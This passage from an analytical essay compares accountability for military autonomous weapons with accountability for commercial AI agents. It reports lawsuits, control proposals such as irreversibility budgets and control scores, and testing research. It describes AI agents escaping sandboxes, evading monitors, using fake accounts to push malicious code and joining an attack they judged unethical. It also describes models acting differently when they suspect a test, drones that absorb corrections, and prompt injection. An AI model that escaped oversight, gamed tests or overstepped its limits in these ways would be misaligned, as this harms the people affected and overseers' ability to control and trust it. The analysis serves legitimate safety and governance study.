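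This answers Sparrow when the gamble was unreasonable. But if the officer took every precaution, the risk was very small, and the weapon still chose to attack a family, she did nothing wrong and nobody is to blame for the deaths. The same is true when a well-made bomb loses a fin and lands on a house, and few people conclude from this that armies may not use bombs. Sparrow has to argue that the cases differ because the bomb merely failed while the machine made a choice. His argument works only if a machine's selection of a target is the kind of choice that takes responsibility away from the person who launched it, which seems hard to defend for current weapons.

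His first premise is about killing, but when an AI agent deletes customer records, the customers mostly want their records back or money. A court can order a company to pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame, under a rule called *strict liability*, which already covers many defective products. Blycha and colleagues call its use for AI agents an open legal question, and warn that companies might avoid agents altogether if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

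### Command without constant control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that there is always a chain of responsibility behind a weapon, because people decided to build it, approve it, send it and give it a mission. They say that those who see a responsibility gap ignore how armies work.

They argue against *meaningful human control*, a popular standard in the treaty debate, which they define as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. A force can't meet that standard when an enemy cuts its communications. They propose *meaningful human command* instead, drawing on Australian military doctrine, which distinguishes command from control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her work is to decide and to lead. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. A commander can give up much of the control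 without giving up command.

Many Western armies already do this with people and call it *mission command*. The commander states her intent (the purpose of the operation, the method and the result she wants) and how much risk she will accept. Her subordinates then decide how to proceed, including when they can't reach her. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this to machines, except for the mutual trust that mission command among people depends on. A commander can have confidence in a machine that has performed well, but the machine can't trust her.

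They illustrate the idea with an invented case. A commander puts an unconscious soldier aboard a driverless vehicle and chooses one of three routes to a field hospital. She tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour adds 7%, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. When the message arrives, she approves the detour, and the soldier reaches surgery.

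The vehicle made a sensible choice, since waiting beside the tree might have killed him. But the approval came after the vehicle had set off, so it can't be what made the detour legitimate. If the vehicle had hit a mine on the detour, she might have said that it had exceeded its orders, and Sparrow's question would have arisen again. She could have avoided this by adding a sentence at the start that allowed detours of up to 10% if the vehicle couldn't reach her. That sentence would have set a lost-contact default, and the decision would plainly have been hers.

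Pointing to a chain of people also shows only that an army can always name someone, whereas Sparrow asked whether blaming that person would be fair. Rules announced in advance do a lot to make it fair. The directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care, and under the Pentagon's principles its people remain responsible for the AI they use. An officer who knows this, understands the weapon and is free not to launch it has little reason to complain about being blamed, but one who lacks the training or the freedom has good reason to.

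In practice, the chain of command has been better at finding responsible people than at holding them to account. Central Command found no negligence in the destruction of the Tornado, and the defense secretary withdrew the one letter of censure over the Vincennes.

### Developer, deployer and user

The engineer's agent has no chain of command. One company, the *developer*, trained the model. Another, the *deployer*, built it into a storage product and chose the agent's tools. The engineer, the *user*, gave the agent a key and a task.

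| | Officer's munition | Engineer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the software | A contractor working to military requirements | A developer with many thousands of other customers |
| Who decided it was fit for this job | Military testers and officials | Perhaps nobody |
| Who set tonight's limits | The officer | The engineer and the deployer, separately |
| Who can give orders to everyone involved | The officer's superiors, apart from the contractor | Nobody |
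| Who can withdraw it | The armed forces | Any of the three companies |
| Who investigates a mistake | The armed forces | Each company, and a court if somebody sues |

Suppose the agent deletes the "old backup" folder and the records cannot be recovered. The developer can say that it warned customers about mistakes. The deployer can say that the engineer chose which folders the agent could access, and the engineer can say that he could not have known how the model would interpret the word "backup". All three may be telling the truth. Contracts between the companies may settle who pays, but the customers who lost their records did not sign them.

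Knowledge is divided in the same way. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from customers' agents into a single job, and it can't see whether a person checks the results later. A developer in that position can't supervise the way a commander does. Armies divide knowledge too. With the Patriot, the engineers who knew about the misclassifications were not the people at the consoles. But the Army could have ordered its own trainers to warn the crews, whereas no one has that authority over all three companies.

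Governments using commercial models are trying to keep the developer out of the chain of command. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed. This makes command clearer, since only the armed forces can stop a deployed model, but it also removes a safeguard if the developer is the first to notice a fault.

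Courts have so far been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's highest court held the parties to trades that a computer program had made without anyone reviewing them. The majority looked for the relevant knowledge and intentions in the mind of the programmer, which works when a program does exactly what its author wrote. The dissenting judge would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. Blycha and colleagues suspect that his approach will last longer as systems become more autonomous.

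### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. It relies on the state's unfair competition law and on *public nuisance*, a legal claim for interference with rights that a whole community shares.

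Bonta comes close to directly denying the responsibility gap. At a press conference, he said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He rejects the story of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, they could escape. He treats the agents' unpredictability as a reason to hold the company responsible.

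He also says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California states in its complaint that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27 of them. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The problem may be common to all the major laboratories, and the nonprofits' suit against five developers, filed four days earlier, suggests that others think so too. But that would be a weak defense if OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

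California wants court orders requiring changes, as well as repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The orders could matter more than the fines, however a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI defendants would owe up to $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of that size. It might instead count every misled customer, which would make the total far larger.

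No court has ruled on any of this. Even if the state won completely, the engineer's situation would remain unsettled, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. It trained the models, built the test and started the agents, so it could shift blame only to the machines.

The suit shows one way companies can be more accountable than armies. An outside official who can demand documents is suing OpenAI, and a judge will hear both sides. US law largely shields the armed forces from lawsuits over combat, and the military itself ran the main inquiries into the Vincennes and the Patriots.

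### Narrowing authority at each step

Blycha and colleagues propose something like a chain of command for agents. Under their *Autonomy Under Law Architecture*, a register would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or organization. Before the agent acts, a separate mechanism would check the action against machine-readable limits that someone with authority had signed.

Their plan for armed forces starts from an Australian policy that requires an identifiable *Accountable Officer* for each function that uses AI. That officer's name stays at the root of the record. Whenever she passes authority to a subordinate, or a machine passes it to another machine, the recipient gets a credential that can't exceed the giver's. If A₀ is the set of actions she may authorize, then

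A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

and nothing further down the line can have a power that she lacked. A machine going out of contact would carry its limits on area, time and targets with it, and its authority would lapse when it reached them. The proposal works through an invented rescue drone in the mountains, which checks each maneuver on a dedicated chip and sends back its records when the link returns.

Under this scheme, the storage agent's standing rule would have needed its own entry, with the engineer's company at the top of the record.

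Narrowing each permission doesn't limit the total, however. Suppose an agent with a cap of 400 deletions may start three others with the same cap, each of those may start three more, and so on down to four levels below the first. That makes 121 agents, none with more authority than the first, and together they may delete 48,400 files. The cap has to be divided among them instead of copied. Blycha and colleagues allow for this with overall ceilings on groups of agents that reproduce, and any simpler version of their scheme would need them too.

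The register also can't control an agent that escapes it. Other systems could recognize a copy without an entry as unauthorized, but it would stop only where they refused to deal with it, so the scheme protects people better as more organizations join. The scheme remains largely untested, and the proposal lists testing among its open questions. It leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

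Choosing whom to name at the root may be harder than keeping the record. The engineer is the obvious candidate because he started the job, but he knows least about the model and didn't decide that the company would have nobody on call. If his employer names him for convenience, he will be in the position of the officer in Sparrow's fourth premise, answering for choices he had little power over. The employer could instead name a manager who can refuse to use the agent, pay for someone to answer its questions, and take overnight calls if nobody else does.

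## Differences in the machine that receives the authority

Whoever the company names at the root of the record will have to answer for a machine that interprets its instructions. The storage agent, for example, had to decide which files counted as ones "nobody needs". An AIM-9 homing missile just steers toward heat, and rewording the pilot's order would not change its path. The third premise of the argument from precedent requires military limits to work on a machine that interprets them, but the most successful limits restrained machines that could not interpret them.

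### Six failures and their older counterparts

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways commanders could lose control of military AI agents, and ties each to an ability that makes agents useful. The names in this table and the judgments in its last column are Sahoo's, but the examples are invented.

| Failure | Example | Counterpart in older automation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | Told to "secure the bridge", an agent drives off the engineers who are repairing it | None |
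| Correction absorption | Told to stop watching a farmhouse, a drone acknowledges the order and picks a new route that passes the farmhouse every ten minutes | None |
| Belief resistance | A commander says some trucks are an aid convoy, but the agent has six reports calling them military and keeps treating them as military | None |
| Commitment irreversibility | A storage agent copies an archive, cancels the old contract and deletes the index, each with permission, and nobody can then find anything in the archive | Limited |
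| State divergence | An engineer tells an agent to undo its last change, meaning Friday's, but it has made 300 since | Partial |
| Cascade severance | One drone acts oddly after receiving false data, its neighbors become wary of it and then of one another, and the whole group stops accepting corrections | None |

Sahoo writes in the paper's introduction that none of the six has an analogue in traditional military automation. The paper's table is more careful and more believable, since it marks only four of them "None". The captain of the Vincennes asked about track 4474 after the computer had given that number to another aircraft, which is a clear case of an operator's understanding no longer matching the state of the system. Even one of the four "None" entries is debatable. In 2003, two Patriot batteries made the same mistake about a Navy jet, and each battery's report made the operators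 more confident in the other's. But people took part in that exchange, whereas Sahoo describes agents that alarm one another without any people involved.

Correction absorption is the hardest to match with a historical example. An agent that makes plans can treat a correction as one more condition and look for the best plan that satisfies it, which may be almost the same as the old plan. The agent can do this without defying anyone, and its acknowledgment of the order would be sincere as far as anyone could tell.

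People show all six too, though. Officers misread orders, comply with them in form only, and trust their own scouts over headquarters. Armies have centuries of experience with this, so in some respects a human subordinate is a better precedent for an agent than a missile is. But armies manage subordinates through years of shared training, promotion and the threat of court martial, and none of these works the same way on a language model.

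### A budget for what nobody can undo

To deal with commitment irreversibility, Sahoo proposes an *irreversibility budget*. Every action a that the agent can take has a score ι(a) between 0 and 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorization to release a weapon scores 1. The agent keeps a running total,

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(a_t)

and when the total reaches the limit set by the commander, it has to pause and ask for permission to continue. It also has to show the commander which actions it plans to take and how much of the budget they would use.

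Suppose the engineer gives his storage agent a budget of 5, where a deletion he can reverse within 30 days scores 0.01 and an email to a customer scores 1. The agent could make 500 deletions, or 300 deletions and two emails, before pausing. The budget therefore provides a way to detect when many small steps add up to a large one, which Burak Oktenli's outside mechanism lacked.

The budget also handles high-scoring actions poorly. The agent pauses only after its total reaches the limit, when it has already taken the action that brought it there. Sahoo's example gives each drone a budget of 5. Those drones only carry out surveillance, but an armed drone with the same budget could release weapons five times before it had to ask anyone. A safer rule would check the total before each action and require separate permission for any single action with a high score.

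The cap of 1 causes a related difficulty. If an email to all customers scores 1, an email to one customer has to score close to 0, and the agent can then send a great many single-customer emails.

Sahoo's plan divides responsibility for the numbers. Developers build the scoring into the agent, the agency buying it checks the scores, regulators set minimum standards for the method, and the commander chooses the size of the budget. How much that budget allows therefore depends on scores the commander doesn't set. If a developer halves every score, a budget of 5 allows twice as much. Developers have a reason to score low because customers prefer agents that rarely interrupt them.

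Sahoo says that a score should reflect how reversible an action is, how much it affects and how urgently someone would need to reverse it, but gives no way to turn those into a number. For files, a company could at least run recovery drills and base the scores on how often its staff recovered the data. Even then the score would depend on circumstances, since a deletion with a 30-day holding period is reversible only if somebody notices it in that time.

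Groups of agents also get a shared budget. In Sahoo's example, eight drones with a budget of 5 each could use 40 in total, but the group has to pause at 25, when the average drone has used just over 3.

### The worst of six measures

Sahoo's other main proposal is a *Control Quality Score*, which shows how well a commander controls her agents at a given moment. The score is the lowest of six measures, one for each failure, which each run from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

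Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks on the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they need the commander's approval for each action beyond basic ones such as holding position and protecting themselves. Below 0.2, they fall back on a preset safe behavior, such as returning to base. A program outside the agents enforces the restrictions by taking away their tools.

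Sahoo illustrates this with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing and checking in with their commander every 15 minutes.

| Measure | Start | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents interpret orders as intended | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Corrections change what they do | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Their beliefs match the commander's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
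| Irreversibility budget left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Recent check-in | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Share of drones responding properly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Control score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept it and become confident in a belief the commander has not endorsed, so the measure for matching beliefs drops to 0.64. At minute 28, she tells them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area. The control score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones can no longer take irreversible actions.

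At minute 33 she resets the beliefs of the drone that resisted correction. Its confidence in everything it inferred from the false data returns to neutral, and it rebuilds those assessments from sources she has verified. By minute 45 the score is 0.86 and the mission is back to normal.

Sahoo chose the numbers in this scenario to illustrate how the parts fit together. They are not experimental results, and Sahoo lists calibrating the measures as future work. Some of the numbers are inconsistent. A control score of 0.86 at minute 45 requires at least 0.86 of the budget to remain, but only 0.71 was left at minute 33. Because irreversible actions use up the budget permanently, the budget measure can rise only if the commander adds to the budget, and the scenario mentions no addition.

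The correction measure, which divides the share of a correction that took effect by a target share, is also inconsistent. A score of 0.67 for 40% implies a target of 60%, but the figures at the start and at minute 33 imply a target of 100%. With a target of 100% at minute 28, the control score would have been 0.40, on the edge of the level at which the drones can only hold position. Whether the surveillance continued would therefore have depended on a target that nobody has calibrated.

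Using the lowest measure reveals problems that an average can hide. At minute 28 the average of the six measures is 0.78, which would have left the drones free to take irreversible actions. But using the lowest measure also makes false alarms more likely. If each measure had an independent 5% chance of reading too low at any check, at least one would do so about 26% of the time. The lowest measure also can't show that two things have gone wrong at once, although Sahoo says it captures their combined effect. If the stubborn drone had obeyed perfectly and the beliefs had stayed as they were, the score at minute 28 would still have been 0.58.

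### The score when nobody can answer

The officer's munition is out of contact for most of its flight, and four of the six measures need somebody at the other end of the link. Nobody can tell whether a correction works without sending one, or compare the agent's beliefs with a commander's when she can't communicate them. Sahoo defines the interpretation measure through tests before deployment and doesn't explain how anyone would update it during flight. Drones could perhaps count how many of their neighbors still respond, if they can reach one another. Only the budget and the time since the last check-in are easy to track on board.

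The check-in measure then determines the control score, because it falls steadily and the score can't be higher than its lowest part. The score therefore works as a timer, much like a key that expires in stages. If the check-in measure reaches 0 an hour after the last check-in, the score drops below 0.8 after 12 minutes, below 0.6 after 24, below 0.4 after 36 and below 0.2 after 48, whatever the drone is doing.

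Under Sahoo's stricter rule for this case, an agent that misses a check-in may take only reversible actions until contact returns. That is a sensible default for a camera drone or a storage agent, but it would stop a loitering munition from striking, so an enemy could disarm it by jamming. Sahoo recognizes that an enemy could attack the controls instead of the agents and calls this "denial-of-governance". Sahoo proposes varying the thresholds at random, keeping them secret and rehearsing such attacks. None of these measures helps when the enemy stops the check-in from arriving.

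The engineer could use the whole scheme because his network works, but he would need a colleague awake to issue corrections. Sahoo also suggests sending harmless corrections, called *control probes*, to test whether an agent still obeys. A commander might ask a drone to turn a spare sensor a few degrees and then check that it did. A probe is useful only if the agent cannot distinguish it from an ordinary order, because otherwise the agent could obey the probes and ignore the corrections that matter.

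### What testers can and can't show

The Pentagon's approval of an autonomous weapon is useful only if the weapon behaves in use as it did in its trials, and the same condition applies to every test of an AI agent. For a seeker that matches radar signals to a stored library, this is a fair assumption.

It is much less safe for agents, according to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. These come down to four: testers can describe in advance what the system might do, it stays the same after testing, its parts behave the same together as they do alone, and a person can supervise it. They conclude that agents weaken all eight, though they based this on reasoning about how agents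 work and did not test any. Secret military programs may already handle some of the problems.

In one of their invented scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another and, an hour before the main attack, removing the unit that screens it. A tester who sorts cases by type would file both moves as "reassign a unit", try one, and learn nothing about the other. In another scenario, three agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but the plans assume different timetables, and the fault appears only when somebody puts them together.

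The hardest scenario for the directive involves an agent's memory. An agent tracks ships for a naval task group and passes its notes from one watch to the next, including its own guesses, which the incoming officer can't distinguish from observations. After a month, those notes affect what the agent does, although nobody has changed the software, the mission or the area. The rule on substantial changes would probably not require another review. The separate rule requiring new tests when a system's operating state changes might apply, but someone would first have to notice the change.

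Richard and colleagues argue that testers can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for planning", but could support narrower ones as methods improve. Testers could establish that an agent works in one declared role and setting, or that every step it took was acceptable, not just the final answer. They could run the same mission many times and report how widely the results vary. They could also show that a checker outside the agent blocks certain actions before they happen.

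That last claim is the most useful because it depends least on what the model does. A tester can check whether a storage key opens the wrong folder without understanding the agent. The other claims need more caution. Makers of self-driving cars already declare the conditions their cars can handle, such as kinds of road, speeds and weather. Those conditions stay fairly stable, whereas an enemy on a battlefield looks for conditions that weren't declared.

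To deal with what remains unknown, Richard and colleagues want test results to have expiry conditions and a named owner, so that someone must repeatedly decide whether to keep an agent in service. The engineer could let his approval of the agent lapse after three months or whenever its stored notes exceed a certain size, as well as when he changes the model.

### Models that suspect a test

A test can also fail because the agent recognizes it. Older machines behave differently under test only if someone builds them to, but an advanced model can infer that it is being tested from details such as company records that look too neat or a password that is too easy to find.

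On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese account of its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came faster than they expected.

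A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently because of it. Anthropic's own audits provide a more relevant figure. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then rated how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. The judge found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

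This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. Anthropic places its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox* (an isolated environment) and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If the change carries over to real use, it is a large improvement in the behavior that matters for an agent left alone overnight. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

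Simple arithmetic shows how much a test could miss. Let w be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and suppose the worst case, in which it never misbehaves when it suspects one. If it misbehaves in a share m of all runs, its rate in the runs it takes to be real is

m / (1 − w)

With m at 3.1% and w at 96%, that rate would be 78%. With w at 43%, it would be about 5%. The figures for m and w come from different tests, and nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves anywhere near 78% of the time in real use. The calculation shows only that a low rate of misbehavior is weak evidence when a model suspects a test nearly every time, and much stronger evidence when it often doesn't suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better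 than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

A low rate of unprompted sandbox escapes is also weak evidence that a model couldn't escape if it tried. The UK institute tested this ability by asking models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute used a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps.

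Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026 the UK institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a working internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

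The institute then recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So the belief in a simulation can't be the whole explanation, and may partly have been an excuse. Other companies' models gave similar results.

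In four other incidents, Claude models had better grounds for the mistake. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Armed forces rehearse in simulators and may well train agents there. After many simulated flights, an agent might mistake a real one for another simulation. A munition's radar library, by contrast, works the same way in an exercise and in a war.

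The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main safeguard. It favors releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing their authorization regularly. A storage agent can be overseen this way. A force that sends a weapon into a valley where communications are jammed can't monitor it there, so it has to rely more on earlier trials, which are less informative when the system can tell it is being tested.

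### What an agent can notice

The ability to interpret instructions, treated so far as a defect, can also prevent harm that no limit written in advance would catch. The missile could not detect that medics had taken over the truck. An agent given the officer's reason for choosing the truck might recognize that it no longer applied. Vasily Arkhipov made a similar judgment on the tower of submarine B-59. The storage agent might likewise read a message about a lawsuit and keep old contracts that met every condition for deletion on the engineer's list.

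Developers have begun to rely on this. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains why they should act in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles, though it keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining human oversight. According to a passage quoted by cheema, Claude should also behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The best argument for this approach is that an explanation can cover cases that a rule's author never thought of.

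There is fairly good evidence that models have such judgment, but not that they act on it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity showed awareness at the time that the actions were out of bounds. OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was unethical. In both cases the models failed to act on their judgment, and a clearer explanation would not have fixed that.

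A force could still benefit from an agent's judgment if the agent may use it only to do less than its bounds allow, never more. A munition could then spare the truck with the medics but could not pick another truck instead. Suppose 1,000 munitions find targets within their bounds, and the officers would have called off 20 of the strikes. If the munitions recognize half of those, they prevent 10 wrongful strikes. If they also hold back by mistake on 5% of the other 980, they miss 49 proper targets. If one wrongful strike counts as much as nine missed targets, preventing 10 makes up for 90 missed targets, so the force comes out ahead. If the munitions held back by mistake 10% of the time, they would miss 98 proper targets, and the force would do better without their judgment.

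A one-way rule also eases a problem that Richard and colleagues call "initiative or insubordination". When an agent that coordinates several levels of command reorders its priorities, it may be responding to new intelligence, as its makers intended, or it may have misunderstood the commander. An outside observer can't tell which. If the agent can only decline, a misunderstanding leaves something undone but doesn't start anything new. Declining can still do harm, for example if the agent declines to operate rocket defenses or to finish moving a set of invoices.

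Sahoo's plan would permit less of this, because it requires an agent to defer when a commander explicitly overrides its assessment, unless deferring would violate a built-in safety rule. This is a good safeguard when the agent has trusted false data, as the drone at the river crossing did, but not when the commander has the false data and the agent can see the ambulances. A built-in rule against striking medical vehicles would help, but the designers would have to foresee the case.

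Judgment also gives an enemy a new way to manipulate the machine. A decoy can fool a radar seeker, but a written message can't. An agent reads text from outside, and someone can hide instructions in that text, a technique called *prompt injection*. A message planted in a captured document might convince an agent that its assigned target is a hospital, or that it should attack a hospital. The one-way rule limits the damage to the first error. Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside test. But the same model used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios in the weakened sandbox, so resisting a stranger's instructions evidently doesn't ensure that a model stays within its own instructions.

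### Drones with general-purpose models

The comparison between missiles and agents assumes that armed forces will keep using machines that don't interpret anything, but this is already changing. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which Richard and colleagues describe as a set of AI agents that will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Its work is closer to the storage agent's than to a Harpy's, because it reads records, uses software tools and has no warhead. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight, but the directive's two senior reviews apply to weapons, and a system that only offers options would probably not count as a weapon.

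General-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, may also come to operate drones. GovAI finds that they still fall short of human operators in both ability and speed, but it expects armed forces to field imperfect systems anyway, especially for non-lethal work and in places without civilians or friendly troops. The absence of civilians and friendly troops also kept CAPTOR safe. GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future, and to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions.

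The models on drones may not be the most tested ones. GovAI points out that the leading American companies keep their models' weights private, so drone makers can't retrain them on military data, and that the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese. A drone maker might therefore take a downloadable model, shrink it to fit the drone's chip and retrain it to find vehicles. Both steps change how the model behaves, so published results for the original would be little help in predicting whether the smaller version stays within its bounds, detects when it is being tested or recognizes a medic.

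GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to arrive first on drones that draw on computers elsewhere, and on small numbers of large, expensive machines. While a small drone of the first kind has a working link, a capable remote model helps it interpret what it sees, and an officer can overrule that model. Jamming cuts off both the remote model and the officer, leaving the drone to rely on whatever small model it carries. It therefore interprets what it sees least reliably when nobody can correct it. A trial with a working link would test the remote model, so testers would have to cut the link partway through a mission to test the onboard one. The officer would also have to write her bounds for the onboard model.
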